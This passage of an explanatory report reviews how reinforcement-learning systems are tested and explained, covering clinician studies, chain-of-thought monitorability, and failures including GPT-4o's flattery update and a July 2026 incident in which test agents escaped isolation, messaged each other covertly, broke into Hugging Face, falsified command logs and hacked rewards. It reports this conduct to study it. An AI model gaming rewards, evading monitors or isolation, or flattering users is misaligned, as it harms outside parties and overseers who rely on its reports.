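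People also overestimated how well they had done. With saliency maps, 47% of answers came from people who said they were confident or very confident, but fewer than a quarter of those answers were right. People's ratings of how well an explanation helped them understand did not correspond to accuracy either. This undermines a lot of earlier evidence, since many studies ask people whether they like an explanation. Towers and colleagues cite a review that found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning.

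The participants were not specialists, and several said the task or the explanations had confused them. The agents also played imperfectly, which may have made their goals harder to recognise. A trained engineer with more time might do better. But the participants always had four options that included the right goal, an advantage an investigator would lack.

In a smaller test, Zhang and colleagues showed eight experienced strategy game players a diagram of how the numbers of different units in a game affected each other. With the diagram, the players correctly predicted what would happen next in 8 of 8 answers, compared with 4 of 8 with a more common explanation, a score for how much each input mattered. The researchers call the test exploratory, and it produced too few answers to establish the size of the benefit. One player thought that part of the diagram contradicted itself until the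 experimenter explained it.

Explanations can help more when they give people a specific job. In a study described in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), people demonstrated a task to correct a robot's reward. The learned reward improved significantly more when the robot's explanation named particular features of the task than when people demonstrated without guidance or after watching the robot's behaviour. In those two conditions, the reward got slightly worse on average. Part of the benefit came from the learning method, which could assume that people were paying attention to the named features. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), explanations built to answer particular questions, such as why a team of simulated rescuers had not done a task, also helped people answer those questions.

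### Doctors who receive explained advice

Medical studies test experts on more realistic decisions, but nobody knows the correct doses for sepsis, so researchers have usually measured how much advice changes what doctors do. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports such an experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors. Each prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients described on a screen. For some patients, the doctors saw only the medical data. For others, they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, a dose recommended by an AI system modelled on the AI Clinician, or that dose with a list of the facts that had most influenced it.

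| Added information | Average difference in fluid (ml per hour) | Average difference in vasopressor (mcg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The differences are measured from the doses that doctors chose with the medical data alone. Seeing the AI's dose had a statistically significant effect on the doctors' choices, and the explanation added nothing to that effect. Doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at only about 2 out of 5, and some said that the listed facts made no physiological sense. Their ratings did not predict how closely they followed the advice.

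This doesn't prove that the explanations were useless. A good explanation should lead doctors to follow sound advice more closely and bad advice less closely, and those two effects could cancel out in an average. To test for this, researchers need to know which advice is bad.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, wrote the AI recommendations themselves. They put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients and received safe advice for four of them and unsafe advice, such as an extreme dose, for two. Each recommendation came with four kinds of explanation. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting requests for a senior colleague's opinion, they caught 92% of the unsafe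 recommendations and missed about six of 76. The nurse then argued for the unsafe advice, and two junior doctors gave in.

Every doctor saw explanations, so the study can't show how many unsafe recommendations they would have caught without them, but eye-tracking gives a hint. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors, who looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe (962 fixations on average, compared with 704). Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommended dose. Each explanation got about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, and the sample was too small to tell whether that difference was real. The doctors seem to have recognised a dangerous dose from their own training, which would help less when advice is wrong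 in a less obvious way.

Outside reinforcement learning, the evidence on whether explanations help people is mixed. The study of 86 doctors cites an experiment on psychiatric drugs in which explanations did not protect doctors from deliberately bad advice. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that when both people and an AI system had misjudged a radiology report, seeing the system's explanation moved people towards the right answer.

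### Trajectory inspection

Clinicians can also look for faults before a policy gives anyone advice. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for systems that learn a model of how patients respond to treatment. The researchers pick cases where the policy recommends surprisingly aggressive treatment or predicts a surprisingly good outcome, then use the learned model to simulate what would happen to each patient under the policy. Clinicians compare the simulation with what actually happened in hospital, and the researchers revise the design and repeat the process.

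Ji and colleagues applied this to earlier work on sepsis and found three faults. The model was biased towards predicting that patients would go home. The policy favoured high doses of vasopressors, possibly because few patients had received them. The model also predicted that some patients would leave hospital while still on vasopressors, which is clinically implausible because staff have to wean patients off these drugs first.

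Having too few patients could cause the second fault. Suppose 200 patients in a certain condition received a moderate dose and 85% survived, while three received a high dose and all survived. A system that compares only these survival rates will choose the high dose. But if the true survival rate on the high dose were only 70%, all three patients would still survive about a third of the time. The average return would look excellent, though a doctor who saw the dose next to the patient's chart might notice the problem immediately.

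Like the videos in the Ms. Pac-Man study, trajectory inspection shows people what a policy does and what happens next, which they can compare with their own knowledge. It doesn't reveal why the network chose an action. Because clinicians see only cases that already look strange, they could miss a policy that was slightly wrong for thousands of patients.

### Readable models or tested performance

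The poor results of many explanations support the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that designers should use models people can read instead of explaining unreadable ones. Rudin argues that an explanation of an unreadable model must be wrong in some cases, since an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. A tree that matches a policy in 80% of decisions is wrong about the other 20%, and the person affected can't tell which group their decision is in. Rudin also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as laboratory results. The SILVER study offers one example from a game, where the readable tree scored higher than the neural network the researchers compared it with.

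In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London argued that patients benefit more from good evidence that a system is accurate and safe than from an account of its reasoning. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades because it worked, before anyone knew how. On London's view, insisting on readable models could lead to deaths if an unreadable one performed better. Zhao also puts more weight on testing, and warns that an explanation produced after the fact can sound plausible without reflecting what caused the decision.

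London's argument depends on tests like those for drugs, but few learned treatment policies have been through any trial on patients. Festor and colleagues point out that a system meant to improve on current care must sometimes recommend treatment that doctors wouldn't choose, and the doctors then have to tell whether the recommendation is better or a dangerous mistake. Good average results don't help them tell which it is for a particular patient.

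Rudin's argument depends on what counts as readable. The AI Clinician's policy is a table of doses for its 750 states, so anyone can look up any entry. But a doctor learns very little from being told that a patient is in state 412. A readable rule can also be wrong, and reading a rule catches different faults from testing it. It is therefore sensible to try a readable policy first when the inputs are ordinary clinical measurements, and to require a trial whether or not the policy is readable.

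### Written reasoning in language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which may supply the missing reasons for a decision. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Developers also care about a more practical property, monitorability, which is whether a reader can detect bad behaviour from the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the reasoning can be far more effective than checking only actions and answers, but changes in training may make this less effective. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes a set of tests to track this.

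A flawed reward alone can make a model's chain of thought harder to monitor. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on three tasks, each with a correct reward and a flawed one. In the first task, the instructions set a word limit, but the model earned the flawed reward only by exceeding it. In the second, the model had to compare two answers that people liked equally, and the flawed reward favoured whichever came from Google's Gemini. In the third, the model earned the flawed reward by writing programs that passed some tests and failed others. The instructions were the same under both rewards, so any difference in behaviour came from training.

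Models trained on the flawed rewards hacked them in 87% of their answers on average, compared with 5% for the others. A second language model read the instructions and the reasoning and judged whether the first model was pursuing the stated task. It flagged only 18% of the answers that hacked the reward. Some models wrote about staying within the word limit and then produced answers three times as long. The reward depended only on the answer, so training changed the answer while the reasoning was still mostly about the instructions.

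Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy that doesn't require knowing the flaw. A language model looks at answers from training along with their rewards and guesses what earns a high reward, and the researchers add this description to the training instructions. Scores for detecting the hacking or the flawed reward rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, and one model's reasoning included the sentence "We need to produce buggy solution". The method makes the reasoning more informative by telling the model about its reward, which the other explanation methods mostly leave out. However, the flawed rewards in these experiments either conflicted directly with the instructions or did not depend on them, and subtler flaws may be harder to describe.

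Newer commercial models also appear harder to monitor. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for its Astra model, which says the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning. One reason may be that stronger models need to write down less of their reasoning. If so, better rewards alone would not keep written reasoning informative.

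### Legal rights to an explanation

European law gives people some rights to an explanation, but not for every learned decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

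In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment (C-203/22). The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step, but it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

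In the discharge example with $L$ at 10, an answer of this kind is easy to give. The patient stayed because her estimated risk of readmission today was 0.20, and she would have gone home if it had been below 0.15. For a neural network that plans over many steps, the hospital would have to change the inputs and run the system again, and the changed inputs could be unrealistic, as they can be with saliency maps. Even a correct answer would not tell the patient why the hospital set $L$ at 10.

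Article 22 generally doesn't apply if a doctor genuinely considers the advice and makes the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It lets people ask the organisation using a high-risk system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they believe harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 covers most of the uses in the act's Annex III, including credit scoring, recruitment and emergency triage. The act's high-risk rules for those uses apply from 2 December 2027, so the right should have practical effect from then. But Article 86 wouldn't normally cover a system that recommends sepsis doses, because such a system would usually count as high-risk as a medical device, under a different annex.

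## Failures in deployed systems and what earlier tests missed

A right to an explanation helps people only after a system has made a decision about them. Developers hope to find bad policies earlier by testing before release. Public accounts of a few systems let readers compare those tests with what happened later.

| System | Score | Reinforcement learning? | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update, April 2025 | Several signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Yes | Public product |
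| Twitter's ranking of posts | Predicted engagement | Apparently not | Public product |
| OpenAI agents, July 2026 | Success at hacking tasks | Yes, in training | Internal test |
| Eva, Greek border testing, 2020 | Infected travellers found | Yes | All Greek borders |

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), and some relied on it for deeply personal advice.

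OpenAI trains these models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

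Suppose the reward is a weighted average of a main signal and user ratings. An honest answer gets 8 points from the main signal and 5 from user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If two teams each propose moving 20% of the reward function's weight to user ratings, each change will pass when tested separately, but the two together will make training favour flattery.

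Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automatic tests of skills and behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for a while, but no test before release measured it. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. Over the following weekend, it monitored early use and feedback, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

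OpenAI's account is good evidence of a gap in the tests but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI changed several things at once, calls its explanation an early assessment, and reports no experiment that removed only the new signal.

### Posts that people react to but do not prefer

Social media recommendation systems often rank posts by engagement, meaning how likely people are to click, reply or share. In a preregistered audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared the posts selected by Twitter's ranking with those users would have seen in chronological order. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts that were hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users also did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected.

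The ranking code that Twitter published in March 2023 predicted how likely a user was to react to a post in various ways, then added up the predictions with fixed weights. These weights determine which posts rank higher, so they have the same role as a reward function, although this method is not reinforcement learning.

Engagement figures could not have revealed this problem, because an angry reply counts as engagement. The researchers found it by asking people what they wanted, though an outside audit can't show what Twitter had tested earlier. The obvious remedy is to rank posts by users' stated preferences. When Milli and colleagues did this, they found less angry and partisan content, but possibly more posts that merely agreed with what users already thought.

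### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

The third failure happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI uses in its products, and they ran as agents on isolated virtual computers. They got around the isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls this a "warning shot".

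The test gave each agent a program with a known flaw and asked it to use that flaw to retrieve a secret code. On 198 of the 898 tasks, none of OpenAI's models had ever succeeded, and some tasks were impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another.

OpenAI allowed outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact found a way to exchange messages through a service for installing software. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

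The agents were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret codes without solving the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained a code, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

Both OpenAI and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describe the attack as reward hacking. That fits the agents' aim, but the attack did not raise their score, so a designer who looked only for behaviour that does would not have predicted it.

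The link to training rewards is an inference. OpenAI found that agents increasingly looked for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools during one training run that contributed to the main model. Some of this behavior earned reward. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software, broke into the original, copied it and received a high score. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that agents learned this kind of behavior when their proper tools were missing or broken.

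OpenAI says only that these rewards "may have contributed". Its account describes no comparison with a model trained without them, and the outside investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforce such behaviour. OpenAI also suspects that the unauthorised messages arose partly because models it had trained to cooperate on shared tasks carried the habit over to tasks they should have done alone. Correcting the rewards for cheating might not remove that habit.

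OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs. In late May, one team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. According to Axios, a security alert on 27 June led staff to the board again, but they decided the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July, the security team rebuilt the software service and unintentionally erased the board. The team's leaders did not know the agents had been communicating. By 8 July, the agents had built another board. OpenAI discovered the wider intrusion only after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on its systems.

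OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but was not using it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring of such behaviour after studying the incident.

Wijk and colleagues had unusual access, including about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and they relied heavily on AI systems to read the material, though they describe those systems as often unreliable. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their own models had also hacked real systems during testing.

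### Eva, a system that worked

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists but could test only about 17% of arriving households for COVID-19. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues) describes Eva, the system that chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry from August until the end of October.

Eva grouped travellers into types, mostly by country and region, and estimated the share of each type that was infected. It sent most tests to the types with the highest estimates and reserved some for types with little data. Without those exploratory tests, within days it would have had no recent data on most countries and could have missed a sudden outbreak in one of them. Repeatedly dividing a limited budget among options with uncertain payoffs is called a multi-armed bandit problem, a simple form of reinforcement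 learning.

At the height of the season, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on countries' published cases, deaths or positive test rates would have. The ratio to random testing fell to 1.36 in October, when there were fewer travellers and Greece could test a larger share of them.

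The system's designers calculated these figures rather than measuring them in a trial. The calculation uses the same kind of weighting as the studies of hospital records. If Eva tested 50 of 100 travellers of one type and found four infections, about eight of the 100 were probably infected, so testing 17 of them at random would have found about 1.4. The weighting is more reliable here than in the hospital studies because the researchers knew how many travellers of each type had arrived and how many Eva had tested, whereas medical researchers have to guess why a doctor chose a treatment.

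Eva was easier to get right than a dosing policy for several reasons. Its reward counted almost exactly what officials wanted, infections found at the border, and results came back within two days. A poor choice wasted a test or missed an infection that random testing might also have missed, and an unnecessary test kept a traveller waiting a day or two for the result.

The designers also met with Greece's COVID-19 committee twice a week, and officials made the final decision on whether to require a negative test from everyone arriving from a given country. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues write in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions* that they chose methods whose reasoning officials could follow. For example, they could show that a traveler type with a moderate estimated risk and a wide margin of error might be much riskier than it looked, which justified tests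 that might otherwise have seemed wasteful.

### A policy changes the situations it meets

Eva needed fresh data partly because its advice changed who travelled. When Greece began to require a negative test from a country's travellers, non-essential travel from that country fell by about 39%. A smaller share of those who still came were infected, so test results from before the change no longer reflected the infection rate among arrivals.

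The same thing can happen in the discharge example. With $L$ at 5 and a readmission risk of 0.20 if the patient is discharged today, sending them home gives an expected return of -1.00, and keeping them another day gives -1.25. Suppose the risk estimates were correct for a period when doctors sent few patients home early. Once the policy sends everyone home, the nurses who visit discharged patients can't keep up, and the risk rises to 0.30. The expected return for discharge is now -1.50, so the hospital should keep patients longer.

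Zhao therefore distinguishes a model that stays accurate for new patients from one that stays accurate in the situations its own decisions create. The AI Clinician's designers tested it on a second hospital's records, which provides evidence only of the first kind of accuracy. Off-policy evaluation can also hide other faults, even when conditions stay the same.

### How many clean trials rule out a rare harm

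Suppose a system causes serious harm with probability $p$ each time someone uses it. If the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that $n$ clean trials leave plausible, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly -3. This is a 95% upper bound. (The shielding researchers' figures were slightly higher because their formula also allows for error in the other direction.)

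| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the test needs about 47,000 trials. A developer who ran 1,000 trials of a system with that failure rate would see no failures about 90% of the time.

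A software company can run 30,000 tests automatically, but a hospital would struggle to find that many patients. The Boston records used to develop the AI Clinician covered 17,083 admissions. For a product as widely used as ChatGPT, even 30,000 trials without a failure may be too few. If each of 500 million weekly users had one conversation, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 50,000 failures a week.

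The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Eighteen dosing decisions for one patient don't count as 18 independent trials, and runs of 1,200 agents that share a message board don't count as 1,200. Thirty thousand tests of agents working alone would reveal little about how a group behaves, since agents can copy one another's cheating, as Vaid found.

### Tests that share the reward's mistakes

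More trials don't help if they measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update with real users used measures such as thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The new reward also used thumbs-up ratings, so training and testing favoured agreeable answers for the same reason. OpenAI later said in its first statement, quoted in a forum post of the same name (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A person may like each flattering reply and still be worse off after a month of them, but neither the reward nor the test measured effects over that long a period.

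A reward overfitted to one algorithm can pass its designers' tests because they adjusted it until it did. Wang and colleagues add that a model and an evaluator that adapt to each other during training often come to share blind spots instead of removing them.

Testers can reduce this risk by measuring something the reward leaves out. Milli and colleagues did so by asking people what they preferred. OpenAI's expert testers did it less formally, by talking to the model, and theirs was the only check that found a problem before release. But testers still have to think of what to measure, and designers face the same difficulty when they write the reward.

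Capable models also complicate testing because they can reason about the test itself. The July agents planned their work around a check they had read about in a research paper. In at least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, or about 7%, an agent had falsified the recorded form or output of commands. A log that a system can alter is poor evidence of what the system did, even though the falsifications they found were small trials and the agents' reasoning concerned the scorer, not human investigators.

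If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the 3/n rule does not apply to real use, however large $n$ is. The July incident is not an example of this, since the agents behaved badly during a test, but it does show how much surroundings matter. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. A result from one setting may therefore greatly overestimate or underestimate the risk in another.

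### When staged release is enough

This might suggest that developers should rely less on tests and more on gradual release, in which a few people use the system first while the developer watches for problems. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that engineers could often correct simple systems this way without much harm. According to Fortune, OpenAI says it has patched "a vast majority" of the reward hacks it has observed.

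A small first release can limit harm when the harm is easy to see. Suppose an update harms one user in 1,000, and a company releases it to 3,000 people before releasing it to three million. The first group has a 95% chance of including at least one harmed user, and would include three on average. If the company notices and withdraws the update, it prevents about 3,000 further cases. Testing before release might have taken longer and still missed the flaw.

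The GPT-4o case partly supports the argument. Through monitoring, OpenAI caught the model's flattery within days, although months of discussion had not produced a test for it, and the company could restore the old model. But the small early release had failed to reveal the problem because OpenAI was tracking whether people liked the model. A gradual release works only if the developer measures the harm in question. OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

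In medicine, deaths caused by a policy can be hard to detect among those that would have happened anyway. Suppose a sepsis policy causes one extra death per 1,000 patients, and hospitals try it on 3,000. In the Boston data, 18.9% of patients died within 90 days. At that rate, about 567 of the 3,000 would die without the policy, and chance alone would typically move that total by about 21, so three extra deaths would be too few to detect. Hospitals that together treated 100 such patients a week would also have treated about 1,300 before they knew the first patient's 90-day outcome.

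Amodei and colleagues expected trial and error to work less well as rewards become more complicated and systems act over longer periods. They also noted that reward hacking can go unnoticed inside a larger system. Behaviour can also change abruptly with model size, at least in simulators, so a new version may not behave like the last one.

Hugging Face's systems were damaged in July 2026, before the first stage of any release, while OpenAI was still working out which safeguards the models would need. Hugging Face had not agreed to try a new product. Monitoring could have helped, but the earlier alerts show that detecting a problem is useless if the people who see it don't understand it or can't stop the system. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they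 can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The case for staged release is therefore strong for systems like Eva or an exercise app, where feedback is fast and a mistake does limited harm, but weak where harm is severe, slow to appear or hard to tell from bad luck. Those riskier systems still need stages, with more protection in each. Zhao recommends that hospitals keep tracking a policy's actions after its trials, along with outcomes for each group and how often doctors overrule it. A significant change in any of these should lead to a review or a return to the old policy.

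### What regulators require

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, build in logging and allow for human oversight. They must also test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The act does not set those thresholds, so it leaves open how many trials without a failure are enough. For most uses listed in Annex III, developers assess their own compliance.

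After release, providers must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for widespread cases or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. These duties should take practical effect from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The EU's medical-device regulation has applied since May 2021 and already requires clinical evidence before sale and incident reports afterwards.

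A medical device that keeps changing is hard to regulate because patients later get a different version from the one regulators assessed. In December 2022, the US Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The FDA completed its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test and introduce them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The AI Act has a similar rule for changes that the developer specified in the original assessment. US manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, usually within 30 days.

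These plans control how a device changes but can't guarantee that its reward is right. A plan might let a manufacturer retrain a dosing policy on new records if each version passes the same tests. If neither the tests nor the reward includes kidney damage, every version could pass while the damage got worse.

Most of these rules also concern products on the market. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a product reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. It is unclear how this applies to an internal test that spreads to another company's servers.

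### Why case reports cannot give a failure rate

Suppose the public learns of ten failures among 1,000 deployed systems. Very different histories could lie behind that number.

| | Many hidden failures | Few hidden failures |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in use | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Systems that failed | 200 | 20 |
| Failures that someone noticed | 50 | 20 |
| Failures disclosed | 10 | 10 |

The same ten reports could reflect a true failure rate of 20% or 2%. A rise in reports could likewise mean more failures, better monitoring or stricter disclosure rules.

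Successes go unreported as well, because nobody has a reason to write about a system that simply works. Eva is well documented because its designers were researchers who published their results, and they might have had less to publish if it had done no better than random testing. The failures in this section also come mostly from large technology companies, so they provide little evidence about hospitals. One of those companies wrote the main account of two of the failures.

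Mandatory incident reports should eventually give better counts of the serious harms that people notice. To turn those counts into rates, regulators would also need to know how often people use each system. The counts would still leave out harms that look like ordinary bad luck, such as the three extra deaths among 3,000 sepsis patients.
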